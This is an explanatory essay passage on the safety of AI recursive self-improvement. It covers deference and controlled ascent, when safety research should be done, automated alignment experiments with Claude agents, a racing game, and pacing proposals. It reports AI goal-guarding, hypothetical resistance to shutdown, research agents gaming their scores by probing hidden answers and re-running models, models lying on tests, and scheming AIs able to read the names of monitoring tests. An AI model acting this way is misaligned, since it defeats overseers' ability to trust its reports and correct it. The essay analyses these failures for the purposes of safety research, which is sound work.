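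*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) suggests that an AI might easily accept a halt if it cannot be sure its successor will share its goals. But it has no similar reason to let programmers use the halt to change those goals, which is the purpose of a controlled ascent.

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) proposes a more continuous form of control, in which an AI has a strong built-in motive to consult people and other AIs whenever it modifies itself, even if this slows it down. Goertzel and Pitt did not think anyone could guarantee a good outcome, but they expected an AI that consulted others to be less likely to go wrong than one that changed itself in isolation. Developers would not have to choose a threshold, but they would have no clear signal when consultation stopped keeping up with the AI's changes. The approach would also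 still depend on the AI having the motive to consult.

That willingness may not last as the AI learns more. Yudkowsky used the term "Bayesian Boundary" for the point at which an AI can predict everything its programmers would tell it. Beyond that point, their statements give it no new information, and he thought a controlled ascent would no longer be possible. A good AI would then act on what its programmers would have said for good reasons, without waiting to be told.

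MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, later made a similar point against the alignment group led by Stuart Russell at Berkeley. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the point with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI doesn't know the colour, so it has a reason to learn from people, but nothing they say about colours will make it doubt that it should make paperclips. Once it has learned all it can, it has no more reason to defer to people than an AI with a fixed goal. Before then, it may even resist being shut down so that it can finish learning.

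This objection matters little if the AI's way of learning leads it to the right goals, because there is then less need for deference. If it leads to the wrong goals, the AI needs to be able to doubt its way of learning as well as its present conclusions. Yudkowsky intended the AI's ability to question its goal system to make this possible, but he described that ability in words rather than mathematics and called his conclusions "still very tentative".

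### What carries over to neural networks

Yudkowsky's deadlines, which depend on an AI's abilities, apply to neural networks more readily than his safeguards do. By his test, an AI needs uncertain goals once it can work out that it should protect the goals it has, and Greenblatt and colleagues observed models doing this in 2024. Today's language models can also discuss whether their developers are fundamentally mistaken, which is the ability that sets another deadline. At least two deadlines have therefore passed, but nobody knows how to write either safeguard into a network's weights.

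Developers can train a model until it describes its goals as uncertain and accepts correction, but they cannot confirm that it holds its goals in the way Yudkowsky intended. In his design, the AI treats a programmer's statement as evidence, whereas in reinforcement learning a human rating changes the model's weights whether or not the model agrees with it. That is an advantage while developers control the training, because they do not need the model's consent. But the model may learn to seek high ratings for their own sake, much like an AI that pursues whatever raises the numbers attached to its goals.

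Teaching an AI human moral reasoning early has turned out easier than Yudkowsky expected, because language models pick it up in pretraining. Developers can therefore teach and test it well before a model can do most AI research.

The improvements counter needs a new unit. A training run adjusts billions of weights many times and produces one successor, so counting adjustments would reveal very little and counting successors would be too coarse. Developers could instead count AI-written changes to their training code that no person has reviewed, which is close to the original idea. At Anthropic, where Claude has written code faster than engineers could review it, that total might have risen quickly. To account for the quality of the changes, developers could also limit how far a model's measured abilities may rise between full safety reviews.

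Halting is easier in some ways than it was in Yudkowsky's scenario. A large training run takes weeks, and developers can stop it and routinely save copies of the model. Some developers now favour waiting periods, which apply the same idea on a fixed schedule. But the software around a model can change much faster. As AI takes over more of the work on that software, an AI may end up maintaining the emergency shutdown code. Developers would need to prevent the AI from changing that code, as Lenat did with part of Eurisko.

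### How Yudkowsky's view changed

In 2001 Yudkowsky was planning to build a seed AI himself. According to Alex_Altair's summary, also called *Creating Friendly AI*, making an AI friendly was supposed to take little work compared with building one. On his website, Yudkowsky later advised readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky dated his change of mind to late 2002, when he realised that his 1997 AI proposals would have been disastrous if anyone had carried them out. He decided he had to stop and admit that he did not yet know how to build a safe AI. He had noticed the problem in 2001 but had not stopped then, because he did not really believe the future could be lost. He had also argued that careful projects must keep moving or careless ones would win. His new rule was "I will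 not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

This strategy is much stricter than finishing each safeguard one step ahead. In the comments, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, called it risky. He thought people who tried to solve the safety problem without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things, and would take so long that someone else would build a powerful AI first. Another commenter replied that there is no point in being first to build a system that leads to a bad outcome, but agreed that studying possible designs could help safety research as long as nobody set out to build them.

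By 2022 Yudkowsky had little confidence that individual projects could prevent disaster by halting. *AGI Ruin* estimates that within two years of one developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do the same. It argues that restraint by every powerful developer would only delay the deadline, unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere. Yudkowsky had also lowered his standard for success from supersaturation to a powerful AI that did something useful on a vast scale with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

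Yudkowsky also no longer thought that anyone could rely on a list of safeguards and the stages at which they become necessary. *AGI Ruin* gives the example of an AI that deliberately looks more aligned than it is. If this problem is about average in how early it appears, around half of superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear naturally after this one. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in weaker systems. But they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in a realistic form and find solutions that still work on much stronger systems, which he said "sounds possibly kinda hard".

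## Which safety research should be done early, and which can be left for later or for AI?

Safety researchers who try to solve every problem in advance will spend some time on problems that never arise, but if they wait for each problem to appear, they may run out of time. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) sets out what this trade-off depends on. It covers threats to humanity's future in general, with AI as its main example.

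### Ord's five factors

The reason to wait is that people understand distant problems poorly. Ord imagined someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learns that another part of AI mattered more or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Yudkowsky's 2001 safeguards are a real example, because nobody knows how to write them into a neural network. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

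His other four factors favour starting early. One is course setting, which means finding out that a field is heading the wrong way and redirecting it. If 100 researchers are working on a method that cannot work on neural networks, showing this ten years before the deadline frees 1,000 researcher-years for something better, compared with only 100 if it is shown one year before.

Ord uses "self-improvement" to mean any lasting gain in what people or organisations can do, for example through training in machine learning, a good set of tools for testing models, or political influence. The earlier they make the gain, the longer they can use it.

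Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people early on could well lead to a hundred hours of later work by others. If a field grows by 20 per cent a year because its members recruit others, one extra researcher at the start means about nine extra researchers after 12 years. But Ord warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

The last factor is serial depth, the number of steps that have to follow one another. To learn whether a repair lasts, for example, safety researchers must first build a way to detect the flaw, then find models that have it, retrain them, and watch what happens to their successors. If each step takes nine months, the whole chain takes three years, however many people work on it. Ord was least sure of this factor, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

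Early work should mostly build resources that will be useful whichever danger arises, including skilled people, money, influence and a better idea of which work to pursue. Work on the details of a particular system should mostly come late, but start early enough to finish its longest sequence of steps. Ord allowed some specific research early on if it would help show whether a risk is real, win academic respect for the subject, or keep a movement from becoming too abstract to survive.

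In 2014 Ord could assume there was plenty of time. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. AI now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research, so the same reasoning favours direct work, and a recruitment drive that takes ten years to produce results is worth much less. Ord also called for quantitative models of the timing question. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* later provided one and concluded that funders should probably be spending more now.

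### Preparing for an early arrival

Owen Cotton-Barratt, also at Oxford, thought Ord's analysis left out a reason for doing specific research early. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), he pointed out that many people can prepare for AI that arrives late, but only those already working can prepare for AI that arrives soon. Their efforts would also be a larger share of the total.

The size of this effect depends on how quickly the returns to extra work diminish. Cotton-Barratt assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra year of one researcher's time then adds less the more work others will do. It adds ten times as much to the chance of success on a problem that will receive 100 researcher-years in all as on one that will receive 1,000.

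He used colleagues' estimates to compare AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. Their median estimates were that an early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as a late one, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later problem would receive 10 times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the early case was worth about three times as much as extra work on the late one.

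This calculation ignores growth. In a second model, work on each problem attracts more work on the same problem, so the value of new work depends on how much each problem has received so far. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes work on it about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models.

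The estimates came from five to eight people and varied widely. The first model gives 0.12 if every figure takes its lowest estimate and 153 if every figure takes its highest. The argument about diminishing returns is more reliable than any of these numbers. Cotton-Barratt also noticed a social pressure against preparing for an early arrival, because if it has a 1 per cent chance, the people who prepared for it will look foolish 99 times out of 100. His 20-year period ends in 2035, and the early case now looks like the one people needed to prepare for.

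### Work that more researchers cannot speed up

Serial depth matters more if AI can supply millions of researchers. Economic models of automated research usually assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell (2026) calls this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers will double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before they can build on it.

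Trammell identifies two limits. Some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, and researchers have to divide up the work, learn from one another and combine their results. Better tools can ease both limits, but someone has to develop them first. Copies of one AI model are easy to coordinate because they start with the same knowledge, but they tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

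These limits also apply to capabilities research, so they do not necessarily put safety behind. That depends on which kind of research has longer chains of steps that must be done in order, and hardly anyone has measured this. Testing whether a repair lasts through several generations of models requires waiting for those generations, while someone making training code run faster may get an answer within minutes. Safety studies that need many long waits are good candidates for an early start, even if AI will later do each step faster.

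### The plan to let AI do the research

OpenAI made automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the safety research, its official plan in 2023. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the plan for a new team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and then use it to solve the rest of the problem. The team gave itself four years. Leike told 80,000 Hours that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating work is easier than producing it, so people could check research they could not have done themselves.

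The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has made the fullest case for having AI do alignment research. His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) uses the term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for an AI that can safely do this research at least as well as the best human experts. If people could align a superintelligence by themselves, they could also build an alignment MVP, because the superintelligence would be one. But they might be able to align a human-level researcher and still need its help to align anything stronger.

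An invented example shows how far such help could loosen the deadline. Suppose that, at today's pace, people need 24 months to finish the safety work and dangerous AI is 36 months away. AI then makes research ten times as fast. In the last two rows, a quarter of the safety work depends on people and stays at the old pace, and none of the steps overlap.

| What AI speeds up | Safety work takes | Dangerous AI arrives after | Pause needed |
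|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 months | 36 months | None |
| Capabilities research only | 24 months | 3.6 months | 20.4 months |
| Both, completely | 2.4 months | 3.6 months | None |
| Both, except the quarter of safety work that needs people | 7.8 months | 3.6 months | 4.2 months |
| The same, but people finish their quarter beforehand | 1.8 months | 3.6 months | None |

AI help shortens the necessary pause from about 20 months to about 4, but the safety work finishes in time without a pause only if people do less than about 6 per cent of it. The last row suggests that people should start with the work that AI will not be able to speed up, including whatever they need to do before they can trust the AI's research, and leave the rest until AI can speed it up.

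Capabilities research may also get more help from AI than safety research does. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate, because researchers can try again after a failure and can ultimately check their progress against objective measures such as revenue, whereas people judging alignment may be wrong. Carlsmith answers that companies have a strong commercial reason to fix AI that cheats on its tests or flatters its users, because those faults are a nuisance in capabilities research too. But he accepts that the fixes might come too late in an intelligence explosion.

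### Nine agents and one score

Leike later moved to Anthropic, where he helped test the plan on a small scale. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as an analogy for people supervising an AI that surpasses them.

Both were small open models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion weights. The weak model judged which of two chat answers was better, and the strong model was trained on those judgements, including the mistakes. The score runs from 0, where the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, to 1, where it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and a strong model trained on correct answers is right 80 per cent of the time, a score of 0.23 means being right about 65 per cent of the time, and 0.97 means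 about 79 per cent.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared results on a forum. One successful method gave the most weight to those of the weak model's judgements that agreed with patterns inside the strong model.

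The comparison somewhat favors the agents. Two people working eight-hour days would have put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they were adapting known methods. The agents could also submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, so part of their gain could have come from tailoring their methods to the test. Results on new subjects are therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, still twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on programming worse.

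The one attempt to use a method on a production model failed. Wen and colleagues took a method that had scored 0.78 in the original test and applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The improvement was half a percentage point, which could have been chance. They suspected that their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude, so this single trial doesn't rule out that the method could work on production models. The result does fit their broader observation that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they are given.

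The agents also cheated. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. In programming, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. Some worked out the hidden correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, but they caught them and threw out the results. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours.

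Trammell's concern about copies thinking alike also applied here. When all nine agents started without separate directions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Giving each agent its own vague suggestion about where to start was enough to keep their ideas different.

Anthropic said the problem it chose was unusually well suited to automation because a single number measured success. The agents needed little help thinking of methods, so Wen and colleagues expect that designing good tests will limit alignment research more than coming up with ideas will. Good tests are useful for many problems, so by Ord's reasoning people should build them early.

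### A weaker model trains a stronger one

A follow-up that August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to search for training methods that would make small open models less prone to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and seeking power. The best method for each behaviour also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

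Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven behaviours the researchers worked on. However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas because they never saw how they performed, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 attempts. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own, which suggests that human advice adds little once the test is in place.

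In the experiment most relevant to recursive self-improvement, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the agent raised the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after full alignment training scored close to that, at 72 per cent.

This is a small case of a weaker AI helping to align a stronger one. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the agent was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning. They detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 methods in the main experiments, mostly agents re-running the same model to get a lucky score. None of the cheating methods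 became a reported result.

Chen and colleagues pointed to two limits that faster agents would not remove. Some dangerous behaviour has no test yet because earlier models were too weak to show it, so the agents would have nothing to improve. Other behaviour may appear only after an AI has worked for days. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, because alignment researchers would wait days for results that capabilities researchers can get in minutes.

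### Errors that survive review

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), describes how automated alignment could fail even if none of the AIs is trying to sabotage it. In its hypothetical scenario, each AI agent in a series helps gather evidence that the next is safe. Before deploying the next agent, developers combine the evidence into one estimate of the chance that it is scheming. If the research simply fails, they know they have no solution. A worse outcome is that nobody notices mistakes in the research, and the developers confidently deploy a dangerous system.

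Such mistakes are likely where a task has no clear standard of success and human judgement is unreliable. Mathematical proofs can be checked against a clear standard, and people can easily recognise a bus in a photograph even though the task is hard to define. But people have neither a clear standard nor reliable judgement for deciding how far the results of an honesty test on a small model apply to a much stronger one. Alignment research involves many such decisions because nobody can safely give a powerful AI a chance to cause disaster and see what it does.

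Human researchers make these mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible ether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Further work in physics usually exposes an error before it does much harm, but a mistake in alignment could lead developers to release a misaligned AI before anyone noticed the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in research done by AI to be harder to spot than errors in human research, partly because developers train AI to produce work that people approve of. Suppose a body of research contains 100 errors and reviewers can see 80 of them. If training removes 90% of the visible errors and none of the hidden ones, 8 visible and 20 hidden errors remain. The research is better, but reviewers may trust it far more than they should because they now find only 8 errors instead of 80.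 AI can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested could see the name.

Combining evidence from several studies is a separate difficulty, because the studies may share a mistaken assumption. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is scheming, and each of ten studies has a 50 per cent chance of exposing it if it is. If the studies are independent and all ten find nothing, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case none of them could have detected scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 2.5 per cent, about a hundred times as high, even though every study reported its results correctly. If copies of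 one model do the studies, they are especially likely to share such an assumption because they have the same training.

Developers could try to train AI to make these judgements well, but training on human ratings would reinforce the raters' mistakes. They could instead train it on similar tasks with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. This approach is limited by how well those tests measure honesty. They could also split a hard judgement into easier parts, perhaps by having two AIs debate it. Bowkis and colleagues object that some parts will still need judgement, and that current methods have no good way to combine the parts when they share hidden assumptions.

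Carlsmith proposes first automating the research that is easiest to check. He separates empirical alignment research, whose claims people can test by experiment, from conceptual research, which they can assess only by thinking and arguing about it. People have a good record of judging empirical research but a poor record with conceptual research. Developers could automate the empirical work, then use a huge amount of it to find better ways of checking the conceptual work. The experiments with Claude support the first step, but the second has hardly begun. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that even routine-looking experiments involve many small judgements, such as which behaviour to look for and how to read the results.

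People can practise judging work that is hard to check now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking non-experts, with AI help, to judge work that normally only experts can assess, then comparing their judgments with the experts' to see how well the method worked. Researchers could also plant errors in a set of papers and see which ones reviewers catch. These studies do not depend on the details of any future AI, so Ord's case for waiting hardly applies to them.

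### The last alignment work that people do

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) calls the full automation of alignment research close to a contradiction in terms, because building the automated researcher is "the last bit of alignment work we do". If people start recursive self-improvement with this researcher in charge of safety and take no further part, the combined system is either aligned with humanity at that moment or it is not. Conitzer thinks an automated alignment process would be better than nothing, but calls relying on it to keep people safe a "Hail Mary".

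Carlsmith would reply that an AI can do alignment research without people giving up control. He distinguishes having an AI researcher as good as the best experts from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer contribute to the safety or quality of its work. Before hand-off, people can check the research as it appears and step in when they find a problem. Conitzer doubts that such checks would be very effective. Judges already tend to defer to simple software that labels a defendant high-risk, and it would be harder still to overrule a superhuman AI arguing that an even more capable one is safe.

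The objection is strongest against a plan in which people leave early. It has less force if they first use AI researchers that they can still check, because the last human contribution then comes after a great deal of extra research. It also applies to the original idea of a seed AI. Carlsmith notes that a seed AI that keeps its alignment while it improves itself is already doing a form of automated alignment research. Anyone who expects people to build a superintelligence with AI help has to decide how good the first helper must be, and many critics of automation simply want people to get further by themselves before they rely on it. (Others complain that people are asking AI to do their "alignment homework". Carlsmith replies that nobody says this about cancer research.)

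The worst AI to rely on for safety research would be a schemer, meaning one that secretly seeks power. Carlsmith thinks the first AIs able to do this research may not be schemers, particularly if they resemble today's models, and that developers may be able to detect or prevent scheming. As a last resort, people could use a possible schemer for research they can check thoroughly, and aim to replace it soon. He finds this option frightening and would first look for another plan, such as slowing down AI development.

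Leike has become more optimistic. His *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) recalls that early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning cheated on tests and lied, but argues that alignment increasingly looks solvable. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him stressing that people still have to do the work. Anthropic wrote in June that alignment was what it was least certain about if AI came to build its own successors. It said models might find solutions that people had missed, or be wise enough to stop if they could not, but today's rare failures might also compound from one model to the next.

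Even a trustworthy AI researcher would need time, computing power and staff to check its work. Carlsmith considers a shortage of these extremely dangerous and has no clever answer to it. He thinks trying to do a great deal of automated safety research during an intelligence explosion would be very dangerous, and that developers would still need to hold back their most capable systems while the research caught up.

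## What rules would make developers put safety first?

Developers could give safety research more time by holding back their most capable systems, but a company that agrees may still go ahead. If a rival starts recursive self-improvement anyway, the company that waited faces the same danger and gets none of the benefits. Rules can make waiting more attractive by penalizing companies that go first, or by giving each company good reason to believe that the others are waiting too.

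### Conitzer's game

In November 2026, Conitzer described this choice as a game. Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gets a benefit of 1 but causes an expected damage of r to both players. If both start, each suffers an expected damage of 2r. The table gives the results for one player, A, and the results for B are symmetric.

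| What happens | A's payoff | r = 1/4 | r = 3/4 | r = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − 2r | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 |
| Only A starts | 1 − r | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Only B starts | −r | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When r is 1/4, A does better by starting, whatever B does. A gets 3/4 instead of 0 if B waits, and 1/2 instead of −1/4 if B starts. B is in the same position, so both start, and both end up better off than if neither had. When r is 3/4, each player still does better by starting, but both then get −1/2, when they would have got 0 if both had waited. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. When r is 3/2, A loses by starting even if B waits, so starting is irrational with or without a rival.

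Starting changes A's payoff by 1 − r, whatever B does. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between 1/2 and 1, and a penalty larger than 1 − r would end the dilemma. At r = 3/4, a fine worth slightly more than a quarter of the benefit would make waiting the better choice for both players, so neither would start or have to pay the fine.

### When a second project adds no danger

Conitzer also considered the opposite extreme, in which recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second project then adds no risk beyond that of the first, and each player gets 1 − r if both start.

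| What happens | A's payoff | r = 3/4 | r = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − r | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Only A starts | 1 − r | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Only B starts | −r | −3/4 | −3/2 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At r = 3/4 the dilemma disappears, because both players gain when both start. At r = 3/2, A does best by matching B. If B waits, A should wait too and get 0 instead of −1/2. If B starts, the danger is there whether or not A starts, so A should also start and get −1/2 instead of −3/2. Both waiting and both starting are therefore equilibria, outcomes that neither player can improve on by changing course alone, but both players are worse off when both start.

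Conitzer compares AI companies to neighbours in a two-family house that may be extremely flammable. Each would refuse to light candles if they lived there alone, but refusing won't save the house if the other lights them anyway. He thinks people could end up in this situation if they had always lit tiny candles and the shops then sold only huge ones. AI companies similarly got used to everyone pressing ahead when the systems were much less dangerous.

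In this version, A needs confidence that B will wait more than it needs the threat of a fine. If A thinks B will start with probability p, starting is worth −1/2 and waiting is worth −3p/2, so A should wait only if p is below 1/3. Waiting is harder to justify with more rivals. If four rivals each have a 90 per cent chance of waiting, the chance that at least one starts is about 34 per cent, which is just enough to make A start as well. When the danger is greater, A should wait even if a rival is more likely to start. At r = 10, it should wait unless it is at least 90 per cent sure that someone else will start.

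Conitzer expects the truth to lie between the two versions. If a second project adds half as much danger as the first, there are still two equilibria at r = 3/2.

### What the game leaves out

The model treats starting self-improvement as a single decision made at one moment. Real companies hand research over to AI gradually and can react to what their rivals do. Some attempts at self-improvement will also stall. Conitzer points out that people could make the decision more clear-cut by agreeing on a red line.

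In the game, the damage is also the same whoever causes it, but many developers think their own project is safer than their rivals'. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gave the example of a company that sees an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if it leads and 60 per cent if a rival does. To that company, stopping alone seems to make a good outcome less likely. All the leading companies can reason this way, though they cannot all be right that the outcome would be better if they led.

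The largest omission is that nobody knows r. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI. The group had to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. One person thought no reasonable list was possible and declined to take part. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from better cybersecurity to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

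Conitzer thinks they disagreed because some imagined a much stronger version of present AI, others an AI that runs its own robot factories, and others an AI whose thinking people could not follow at all. A developer who puts r at 1/4 and a critic who puts it at 3/2 disagree about which game they are playing, so they will also disagree about whether it needs rules.

### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

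On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and limits on capability that depend on progress in safety. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable frontier model could not use it to improve future frontier models for 60 to 90 days. A government agency could later make the wait much longer.

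Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, the company can use a new model for safety and security work immediately. But for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei argued that even 14 days would prevent a new model from starting on its successor at once and give researchers time to study the new model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) took the gap between the two waits as a sign of pressure on the company from investors and competition.

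Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says it will extend the delay if its security and alignment are not good enough by then. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 others following. It has also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company's staff still decide whether they have done enough, much as the programmers would in Yudkowsky's controlled ascent.

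A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how outsiders could tell a real delay from a convenient one, since a company that had just finished pretraining might have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another commenter thought an employee would expose a fake delay. Amodei's more general answer is to have outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors do. Anthropic has begun to do this.

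*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, to mark the start of a waiting period. A known start date makes the waiting period easier to inspect. For a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, the company could use that version only for safety testing. Training could continue in the meantime. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for example to counter another model that was already causing damage.

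Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" could leave a loophole for companies that improve their models in small steps. Under annawang's rule, each new model is always compared with the last model that completed its wait. If the threshold were 10 per cent and each version were 5 per cent better than the one before, the second version would be 10.25 per cent better than that model and would have to wait.

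### Limits on ability, and demands to stop

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei. They want limits on how far AI may exceed people in intelligence, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something they cannot understand. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, wrote that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are more concerned with how far it advances.

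Enforcing such a limit requires measuring the AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing common limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten every time, its perplexity is 10. Stronger models usually have lower scores. Larsen, Lifland and Westover support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) but prefer other measures. A developer could worsen a model's score without making it much less capable, for instance by training it never to use the letter Z. Pachocki noted that perplexity is also hard to compare between companies and misses progress made after pretraining.

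The July employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, was more modest. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. More than 1,100 AI workers signed it, and according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter would not delay anything by itself, but most of the stricter proposals depend on such tools.

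The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, wants much more. In September, Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, called on governments to make companies limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. He also urged governments to invest in hardware that could verify a deal between the United States and China, and not to shield companies from liability. In November, the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, said in its *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that Anthropic should stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and push for a law that also binds its competitors.

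| Proposal | What it delays | For how long | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's law | Using a much stronger model to improve its successors | 60 to 90 days at first | A government agency and evaluators inside companies |
| Anthropic's wait | The same, for each model that advances the frontier | 14 days | Anthropic, with outside evaluators on site |
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic, with outside evaluators on site |
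| Altman and Brockman's limits | AI too far beyond human intelligence | Until safety methods and human abilities improve | Developers would agree on common measures |
| Employees' letter | Nothing yet | No set period | The letter asks for tools to make checking possible |
| Future of Life Institute | Recursive self-improvement | Until research has made it safe | Independent oversight, with hardware checks between countries |

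### How much time the delays would buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put some of these delays into its computer model of AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), it estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or roughly an hour and a half for each day of delay.

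The model simulates how AI speeds up research on its own successors while computing power grows at a fixed rate of about 180 per cent a year. The forecasters add a delay and measure how much later an ability arrives. They give the median because the results vary widely with the assumptions. The training delay has a small effect because the rest of Anthropic's research and development continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

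Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since a delay can use up much of a company's lead with little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The figure of 2 to 3 days also excludes any benefit from the work done during the delay. The delay will have achieved part of its purpose if Anthropic secures its weights before there is a more dangerous model to steal.

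Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new generation. Lifland estimated that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, though Amodei's wording might not cover them all.

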